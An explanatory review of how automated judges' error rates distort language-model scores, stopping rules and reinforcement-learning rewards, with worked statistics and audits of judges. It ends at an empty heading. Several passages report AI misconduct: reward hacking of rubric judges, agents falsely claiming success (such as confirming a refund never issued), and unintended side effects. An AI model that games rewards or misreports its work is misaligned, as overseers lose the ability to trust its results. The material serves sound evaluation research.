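# How Judge Error Rates Affect the Evaluation, Stopping and Training of Language Models

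## What an automated judge is and how its errors are counted

Developers of language models need to know whether their models' answers, programs and agent runs are right. People cannot check them all, so software does most of the checking. A *judge* is an automated system that decides whether an output is correct or acceptable. Usually it is a language model that receives the question, the output and often a reference answer, and returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". A *rule checker* is a judge made of ordinary code, such as a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, or a set of unit tests (short programs that run software and check what it does). Much of the literature calls all of these "verifiers".

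The simplest use of a judge's verdicts is to report a score. A developer runs a model on a set of problems and publishes the share of outputs that the judge accepts, called the *judged success rate*, q. This can differ from the *true success rate*, p, which is the share of outputs that are correct. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe publishing q alone as common practice and warn that some reported improvements may come from the judge's mistakes.

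A verdict can also trigger a *stopping rule*, which ends sampling, revision, debate or training when a signal meets a condition. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty unit tests, mentions a simple one called "resample-until-pass", in which a model keeps writing new programs until one passes the tests. The search ends with a bad program if the tests wrongly pass it, and the model has to write another program if they wrongly fail a good one.

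The last use of a judge is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward the outputs that received the highest rewards. The reward can be the judge's verdict alone, 1 or 0. For open-ended tasks, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a common alternative in which developers write a list of criteria (a rubric) for each prompt, a language model grades the output on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the output satisfies.

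*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method for this training. The model first writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the DeepSeekMath runs, and the judge scores each one. The training software then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. Suppose the judge accepts two of eight answers, scoring those 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so each accepted answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected one about −0.58. The calculation uses only the judge's scores, so if one of the two accepted answers is wrong, the training pushes the model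 toward it as hard as toward the right one. If all eight answers get the same verdict, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 100 of them correct and 100 wrong, and a judge delivers these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 85 | 100 |
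| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Suppose a judge grades 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, and accepts 95 of the correct outputs and 15 of the wrong ones. The *true-positive rate* (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, here 0.95. The *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, which is one minus the TPR, or 0.05. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 0.15. One minus the FPR is the specificity, here 0.85. The true success rate p is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 50%. The judged success rate q is the share that the judge accepts, here 110 of 200, or 55%.

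*Youden's index*, J, is TPR minus FPR, so here it is 0.80. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rate or Fate?* that J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A judge with a negative J accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones, which is worse than having no judge. A judge that accepts every answer gives every model a score of 100%, but its TPR and FPR are both 1, so its J is 0.

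People often describe a judge by its agreement instead, the share of its verdicts that match the truth. In the table, that is (95 + 85) / 200, or 90%. Agreement leaves out a lot of information. The next table compares this judge, called "lenient", with two others at different shares of correct answers.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | q when p is 50% | Agreement when p is 50% | Agreement when p is 90% | Agreement when p is 10% |
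| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 55% | 90% | 94% | 86% |
| Strict | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 45% | 90% | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

When half the answers are correct, the lenient and strict judges both agree with the truth 90% of the time, but the lenient judge overstates the model's success rate by five points and the strict judge understates it by five. Their agreement with the truth also moves by eight points when the mix of correct and wrong answers changes, although neither judge has changed. A judge that accepts every answer reaches 90% agreement on a model that is right 90% of the time.

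Real judges show the same pattern. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on students' programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the human labels about 91% of the time, though its J would be 0.21.

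Choosing a judge by agreement can also select the wrong one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges that look for violations (the positives) in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contain one. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the clean responses. Judge B finds 57% and wrongly flags 8%. Judge B has higher agreement, 90% to 85%, because nearly all the responses are clean, but Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2 and gives the same ranking. They prefer a single number because comparing two rates gives no clear winner when one judge has better sensitivity and the other has better specificity.

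That is a reasonable argument for using J to choose a judge that will compare models. But J doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict either, since the lenient and strict judges above both have a J of 0.80. A stopping rule requires both error rates, because a false acceptance ends the search while a false rejection only prolongs it.

### What the errors depend on

So far TPR and FPR have looked like fixed properties of a judge. Whether they are depends on what produces the mistakes.

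A *random error* is a wrong verdict whose chance depends only on whether the output is correct. A judge that reverses one verdict in ten at random makes random errors. The chance of a *systematic error* also depends on some other property of the output or the task, as when a checker accepts any number within 1% of the right one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the two error rates stay constant during training if the errors are random, but can drift if they are systematic, because the model may learn to produce the property that gets wrong answers accepted, or to avoid the one that gets good answers rejected.

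An *exploitable error* is a systematic false acceptance that a model in training can learn to cause. For example, a judge might pass every answer that contains a certain keyword. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) add that in practice the model must also produce whatever triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce it. Some systematic errors have no such trigger. The wrong programs in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* pass the tests but look like honest attempts, so a model has no obvious trick to learn.

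*Differential error* is judge error whose rate differs between the systems being compared. If a judge marks agents down for skipping a courtesy message, and only the new version of an agent skips it, the new version looks worse than it is. A systematic error becomes differential when the two systems differ in the property that triggers it.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, takes this term from the statistics of measurement error and points out that a judge may treat two versions identically on every task and still have a lower TPR for the newer one. This happens when the newer version solves extra tasks whose solutions are hard to recognize. A gap between two versions' error rates therefore doesn't prove that the judge reacts to anything about the versions themselves.

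### Wrong verdicts, wrong keys and bad criteria

A score can be wrong because the judge made an error, or because the question or answer key is faulty even though the judge did its job. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a judge error. A school mathematics question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, which is seven dollars. The automatic grader marked "$7" as correct and "$7.00" as incorrect, although the question and the key were both fine.

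An error in the answer key looks the same from the outside as an error by the judge. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a benchmark in which models apply tax rules. The instructions set a minimum of zero for one amount, but the program that generated the reference answers left out that minimum. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. On those 27 tasks, a judge that compared answers with the original key without error would reject a model that had followed the instructions.

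Badly written criteria are another source of error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical training run with a strong judge and a rubric that rewarded completeness more directly than it penalized wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. Programming benchmarks have this problem too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

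It is not always clear whether a judge has made an error. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, note that giving 1 + 3.14 for 1 + π is wrong in an exact computation but can be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. They reviewed 80 cases in which their own judge still disagreed with the labels, and found that 53 came from annotation problems or ambiguity and only 27 were errors by the judge. Counting all 80 against the judge would have overstated its errors in that sample about threefold, and improving the judge would help only with the 27.

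### What makes a label trusted

Researchers count a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with *trusted labels*, which are verdicts they treat as true. A trusted label comes from an expert, from running the code, or from a checked answer key. Outputs that have both a judge's verdict and a trusted label form a *calibration set*, which researchers use to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR.

Part of the trust in the reference comes from the method that produces it, which is slower or more expensive than the judge and ideally independent of it. The rest comes from a decision not to question the reference further. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human raters do not disagree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, and they take the result as the truth. Li is more guarded and calls test results "reference standards, not ground truth".

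Li's caution seems right, at least for unit tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that people had already screened, and it grades a solution by running tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. (OpenAI picked tasks with many failures, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower.)

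The tests also pass some incorrect code. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that about one in five "solved" solutions from the top 30 agents was wrong, and under its stronger tests the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a similar figure, 26.8%, from an audit using new tests written to distinguish each passing solution from the reference fix. That audit assumes the reference fix is correct, so it too depends on something people wrote.

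Experts also miss errors. *DeepSeekMath* estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of ratings of mathematical reasoning carefully prepared by trained annotators, are wrong. An expert working with Truong and colleagues found 16 invalid questions that an earlier systematic revision of a well-known mathematics benchmark had missed. Some of these may count as invalid only under a broader definition, since the earlier revision did not look for grading faults.

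Wrong labels usually make a judge look worse than it is. If 5 of every 100 labels in each row of the first table were wrong, a perfect judge would appear to have a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. Wrong labels can also hide a judge's errors, when the judge gives the same wrong answer as the label.

Researchers study judge error in several ways. Audits compare verdicts with trusted labels to measure how often a judge errs and in which direction. Mathematical analysis shows how given error rates affect a score, a stopping rule or a training run, provided its assumptions hold. In *error injection*, researchers deliberately change verdicts at a chosen rate. Doing this in a simulation on a finished study shows whether the published conclusion would have held with a worse judge, and doing it in a training experiment shows what a model learns from faulty rewards. Trials of stopping rules measure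 whether a process ends too early, too late or with a wrong answer. Comparisons of released agents keep the judge fixed and test whether its verdicts and the trusted labels give the same winner.

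## Audits of judges against trusted labels

Rule checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. In a study cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Cai and others tested one judge of each kind on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The rule checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. J is therefore about 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the language model.

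A rule checker is strict because it recognizes only the forms of an answer that its programmers planned for. According to the survey, at least 99% of the answers that rule checkers accept in mathematics are right, but their average TPR is only 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions it drops to between 0.35 and 0.58. One audit went back over 226,000 responses that a rule checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, usually because the language, format or notation differed from the key. (That is a share of the rejections, so it isn't an FNR.)

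A rule checker's FNR depends heavily on its settings and means little unless they are reported with it. Another audit tested four configurations of popular mathematics checkers on the same set of answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. One configuration accepted 95.2% of them and another 53.8%. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of the answers. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more.

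Unit tests are also rule checkers, but they tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a program passes if no test exercises its fault. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of the disputed programs were wrong. Tests can also reject correct programs. When researchers had a language model write repaired tests, 61.9% of the repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, and the evidence fits that better than a simple division into rules and models.

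Language models have their exceptions too. The table gives error rates from the survey, with J calculated from them.

| Judge | Material | FNR | FPR | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule checker | MATH-500 answers | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | MATH-500 answers | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Weak rubric judge | Medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge | Science criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |
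| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics solutions | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model that scores each solution, so someone has to choose a passing score. A higher passing score makes any such judge stricter. The wrong solutions in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes. The trusted labels for the rubric judge came from a panel of stronger language models, so the audit would miss any error that the panel shares with the judge. Some generative judges also accept answers with no content.

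Giving a judge the correct answer reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of solutions to eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge received the question, the solution and the reference answer, and gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. The best judge, Phi-4, agreed with the trusted labels 89.55% of the time. The top judges reached 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The trusted labels came from a rule checker that extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, so some of the disagreements may be the checker's mistakes.

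Judges appear most accurate when their task is narrow. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), agents look for flaws in design proposals for real software, and language models check the agents' findings against points that the projects' own experts had raised. Two people graded 852 of these checks, from 28 responses, and agreed with each other on 89.6%. A single verdict from a language model agreed with a person on 89.9%, so the judge could stand in for either of them. On the 763 checks where both people agreed, the majority of nine verdicts matched their grade 95.8% of the time. These agreement rates don't show whether the remaining errors favor the agents.

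*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that two experts rated the quality of its tasks and grading criteria on a five-point scale, and their ratings were at most one point apart in 95.9% of cases. This is good evidence that the criteria are sound, but it does not measure how often the judge applies them wrongly.

### Agents

An agent's run is harder to judge than an answer. The judge receives a trajectory, which is the record of the agent's steps, and has to work out what those steps actually changed.

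*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared 12 language-model judges with expert labels for more than 1,300 trajectories of web agents. It also checked the rules that web benchmarks normally use for grading and found that they rejected many trajectories the experts considered successful. As a result, the published success rates of some agents were too low.

Newer judges do fairly well at identifying successes on these runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the trajectories, 32% of them successful, and found AUROCs between about 0.87 and 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5.6 reasoned first, 81.8% of the runs it accepted were real successes, which implies an FPR of at most about 0.10. The same judges were poor at spotting unintended side effects, such as an agent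 changing something it should have left alone. Their F1 score, which combines the share of side effects found with the share of alarms that were right, was only 27% to 34%, though these figures are rough because only 19 runs had side effects. For needless repetition, their F1 scores were 84% to 90%.

Judges can also be less accurate on long runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which uses a different set of trajectories, found that judges' accuracy was fairly stable on runs shorter than 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Judges that compared two full trajectories at once lost the most accuracy, probably because they had twice as much to read. In long runs, judges often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end if the earlier turns had gone well. Long runs may also come from harder tasks, so length may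 not be the whole cause, but a TPR or FPR measured on short runs is still a poor guide to the same rate on long ones.

Agents that fail a task often claim success, and judges tend to accept these claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied this in tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which software checks the final state of a database, so the trusted label doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a message that claimed success, such as a confirmation of a refund that the agent never issued. Advani had five language models judge 295 runs, using several prompts. None separated false claims of success from real successes with an AUROC above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Confident closing messages raised the judges' scores whether or not the task was done. A simple classifier trained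 on word patterns reached an AUROC of 0.83, so the transcripts contained usable evidence.

These results look far worse than the 0.87 to 0.93 for web agents, partly because of how the failures were selected. Advani's comparison included only failures that the agent had described as successes, while an ordinary sample also includes failures that the agent reported. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

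Advani reports the same weakness on AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated personal apps, but that evidence is less convincing. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded an outcome, the agent recorded a success in 1,425 (75.8%). Three judges then received 100 of these false successes and 100 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a failure, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Because all 200 runs had failed, a perfect judge asked whether the agent had completed its task would have rejected every one and also scored about 0.5. The result shows that the judges could not tell which failed runs the agent had recorded as successes, but it doesn't show that they accepted failed runs.

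Faults can also go undetected because of the software around a judge. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People read the conversations in full and found nine recurring problems in one batch. The automated gate that passes or fails each conversation caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none.

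The 0 out of 23 is the detection rate of the whole system, and the judge's own rate was probably higher. The gate ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped working or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations that all passed the gate, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where a customer confirms an order. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. However, a note about a suspected bug is not a confirmed detection.

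### Planted errors

Reviewers may miss some of the same errors that a judge misses. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a known error to a correct output and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

Such a test also needs the undamaged originals, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows. Mohammadi planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault. These faults don't change the reply, so the judge's input was the same with and without them, and it must have flagged the clean runs just as often. Without the clean runs for comparison, its flag rates could be mistaken for partial success. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of 100 clean runs. Mohammadi recommends subtracting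 the share of clean runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged, which gives J measured on matched pairs.

The largest of these tests concerns CoT-Pass@k, a measure of mathematical ability that counts a solution only if the final answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four damaged copies of each. Three judges graded all 3,600 versions. R1-distill is the measure's original judge, and the other two are larger. The table shows the share of solutions that each judge accepted.

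| Change to the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number altered midway, final answer still right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, final answer still right | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer altered | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Correct answer replaced by the same wrong one throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

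For V4-Flash, J is about 0.75 on altered final answers and zero on numbers altered midway through the solution. A single J would hide that it checks answers but hardly checks reasoning. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 also accepted a wrong answer more often when the reasoning had been altered to agree with it, even though those solutions contain more errors. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning had been altered to agree.

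A lenient judge might treat one altered number as a typo, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand that each altered number affected the later steps. This doesn't explain the results in the last row of the table, where the solution's conclusion is wrong.

The audit also affects how to interpret CoT-Pass@k, which should fall below the ordinary success rate when a model reaches right answers by bad reasoning. With 64 attempts per question, the difference averaged 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 points for a newer one. The smaller difference could mean that the newer models reason more soundly, but a judge that overlooks reasoning errors would also produce a small difference for any model whose answers are usually right.

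Planted errors in agent transcripts give more mixed results. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited 16 transcripts to break the grading rules and 16 to comply with them. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the violations and 15 of the compliant transcripts correctly, so it leaned toward accepting. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 14 and 12 right, so it leaned toward rejecting. A difference of three transcripts is too small to rank the two judges, but Gemini's result is another sign that not all generative judges are lenient.

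### Hard questions

A judge's average error rate can hide much worse performance on hard questions. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer each of 15,336 questions many times, then had a judge rank the explanations behind these candidate answers. Where correct candidates were rarest, the judge ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Its ranking improved quickly as correct candidates became more common, reaching half of its total improvement over chance when 14.7% of candidates were correct.

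The pattern remained when Ji and colleagues always showed the judge two correct candidates and six wrong ones, so having fewer correct explanations to find probably doesn't explain it. More likely, questions that produce few correct answers also produce wrong answers that look convincing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the halfway point rose to 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones.

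The pattern did not hold when a different model, Mimo v2.5, wrote the candidates with its reasoning mode off. The judge's ranking then hardly depended on how rare the correct candidates were. Overall, combining the judge's rankings with a count of how often each answer appeared raised accuracy to about 71%, from 63.8% for a simple majority vote. But the judge's ranking was worst when correct answers were rare, which is when developers most need its help to search for one.

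### Panels of judges

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with five judges this rises to 94.2%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right 80% of the time, however many judges there are.

Statisticians describe the cases in between with an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

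k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With no correlation, k judges are worth k independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent votes, 32 are worth 1.94, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

Real panels come close to this example. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 language models three sets of questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. An earlier study they cite found about two for a panel of nine. When they compared the spread of the panel's answers with the spread of human answers to the same questions, the 32 models did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. More models of the same kind would have added very little.

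People often disagree about these questions. When a question's official label is debatable, many judges will disagree with it, and the calculation counts this as a shared error. Some of the measured correlation may therefore come from debatable labels.

Asking one model several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had several models each judge the same 419 difficult comparisons between two answers repeatedly. The correlation between a model's errors across repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 in one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 in another. Forecasts of the panels' accuracy that assumed independent votes were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for forecasts that used the measured correlation. Panels that mixed different models were also less accurate than independent votes would have been.

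Majority voting produced small gains in other audits too. Laddha and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three small judges was 0.06 points better than the best single judge. In *SLR-Eval*, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised agreement with each human reviewer by about one point.

Judges that work in different ways can still disagree with human labels on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that outputs only probabilities and writes no reasoning, on 5,003 human-labeled items. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Not all of these disagreements with the human labels are necessarily mistakes, since the judges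 may have shared a reading of the criteria that differed from the human raters' unwritten conventions. Either way, passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Choosing the panel more carefully helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with individually less accurate models whose errors overlapped less. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

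Correlated errors also weaken the common practice of validating judges by comparing them with other judges. The study that introduced CoT-Pass@k defended its judge by citing the judge's agreement with larger models. But the planted errors showed that the larger models also miss faulty reasoning, so the agreement was poor evidence that any of the judges had checked the reasoning.

### When the outputs change

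All these error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and the same judge's error rates can change greatly on other outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a judge that worked without a reference answer. Its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models that wrote the answers became stronger, presumably because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. The judge also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

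A developer can use the error rates from an audit to correct a reported score only if those rates still hold for the outputs being scored, and they may change with a new version of an agent. Training is a harder case, because an audit of outputs from before training can miss an exploitable error entirely if the model rarely triggered it then. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits understate this risk, though they know of no direct measurement during training. They recommend measuring a judge's FPR and FNR on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

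## Mathematical analysis of scores measured with an imperfect judge

Once an audit has measured a judge's TPR and FPR, simple arithmetic gives the score that the judge will report. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct outputs, which make up p of the total, and a share FPR of the wrong ones, which make up 1 − p. The judged success rate is therefore

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + J × p.

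The lenient judge from the first section has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.15. It reports a score of 55% for a model that is right half the time, and 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.90, or 87%, for one that is right 90% of the time. The reported score equals the true accuracy p when p = FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 75% for this judge. Its scores are too high for models below 75% accuracy and, despite its leniency, too low for models above it.

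If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for two models, the measured difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by J. A true gain of five points is measured as four points when J is 0.80, and as one point when J is 0.20.

### Correcting a single score

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / J.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the lenient judge accepts 71% of a model's outputs, the corrected score is (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.80, or 70%. The correction is valid only if J is above zero and the judge's error rates are the same on the new outputs.

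An evaluator never knows q, TPR and FPR exactly, because each comes from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in one approximate variance:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, m₀ is the number of wrong outputs in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of correct ones. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the corrected score. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples.

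Only the first term shrinks when the judge grades more outputs. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 accepts 60% of a very large number of outputs, which gives a corrected score of 50%. If the calibration set contained 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, the interval runs from about 41% to 59%, and grading more outputs will not narrow it. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of such a judge, with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, an interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was near the few values where the judge's errors cancel. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

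Dividing by J makes the correction unstable when the judge is poor. If chance moves q by two points, the corrected score moves by 2.5 points when J is 0.80, but by 20 points when J is 0.10. With a J that low, the corrected score can easily be below 0% or above 100%.

An evaluator could also ignore the judge and have a person label a random sample of the model's outputs. In the example above, 200 such labels would give an interval of about seven points on each side, compared with nine for the corrected score. Lee and colleagues found that, when the judge's two error rates are equal and the calibration set is large, the correction does better only if J is at least 0.71. That threshold is for the most favorable case, a model that is right half the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good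 enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of paired answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore most attractive when an evaluator can reuse labels from an earlier audit, although its assumption that error rates are stable is also most doubtful in that case.

Sometimes an evaluator knows only a range for the error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) handles this case by searching for the most likely success rate while keeping the TPR and FPR within stated bounds. The evaluator must then justify the bounds instead of two exact rates.

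### Repeated success

For an agent that people rely on every day, a long run of successes in a test means more than a single success. A common measure of this reliability, pass^k, is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k.

Judge error compounds in the same way. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 0.95 and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. The judged success rate is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.86. The true chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95⁸, or 0.66, but the judged chance is 0.86⁸, or 0.30, so the error grows from nine percentage points on one attempt to 36 on eight.

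*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives how precisely a limited number of attempts can measure pass^k, using an unbiased estimator. The estimator is unbiased only with respect to random variation in the attempts, so it does not correct a judge's errors. If an evaluator enters a judge's verdicts, the estimator's expected value is 0.30.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent across attempts. Suppose instead that the judge repeats its errors on every attempt at the same task. It accepts every correct output on 90% of tasks and rejects every correct output on the other 10%. Separately, it accepts every wrong output on 10% of tasks and rejects every wrong output on the rest. Its TPR, FPR and q are the same as before, but eight acceptances in a row are far more common.

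| What the judge does on a task | Share of tasks | Chance that it accepts all eight attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts correct outputs, rejects wrong ones | 81% | 0.66 |
| Accepts everything | 9% | 1 |
| Rejects everything | 9% | 0 |
| Accepts only wrong outputs | 1% | almost 0 |
| All tasks | 100% | 0.63 |

The judged score of 0.63 is close to the true score of 0.66 only because two large errors nearly cancel. Whatever the agent does, the judge marks every attempt as a success on 9% of the tasks and every attempt as a failure on another 9%. An evaluator who assumed random errors and worked backward from 0.63 would calculate that the agent succeeds on 105% of its attempts.

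Real judges seem to fall between these extremes. SkillForgeBench (Li et al.) ran one judge twice on the same agent runs and compared 941 decisions with human ones. The two passes differed from the human decisions 3.61% and 3.40% of the time, and from each other 3.29% of the time. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must agree, so these rates imply that both passes were wrong on about 1.9% of the decisions. That is roughly half of each pass's errors, whereas independent errors would have coincided on only 0.1% of the decisions. These figures apply to regrading the same run, and a new attempt at the same task may look different enough to get a different verdict.

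*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) applied a stricter standard to real agents, counting a run as a success only if the agent had also followed the required procedure. For one agent, success on a single attempt fell from 0.79 to 0.58, a loss of about a quarter, while the chance of four successes in a row fell from 0.58 to 0.24, a loss of more than half. The chance of at least one success in four attempts fell only from 0.92 to 0.87. These drops reflect the new definition of success as well as any judge error, but a judge that wrongly rejected the same runs would lower the scores by the same amounts.

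The original 0.58 is also well above 0.79⁴, which is 0.39, because the agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and often fails on others. For the same reason, an evaluator has to correct the success rate for each task separately, rather than correct the average and raise it to the fourth power. This requires knowing the judge's error rates on each task.

### Comparing two versions

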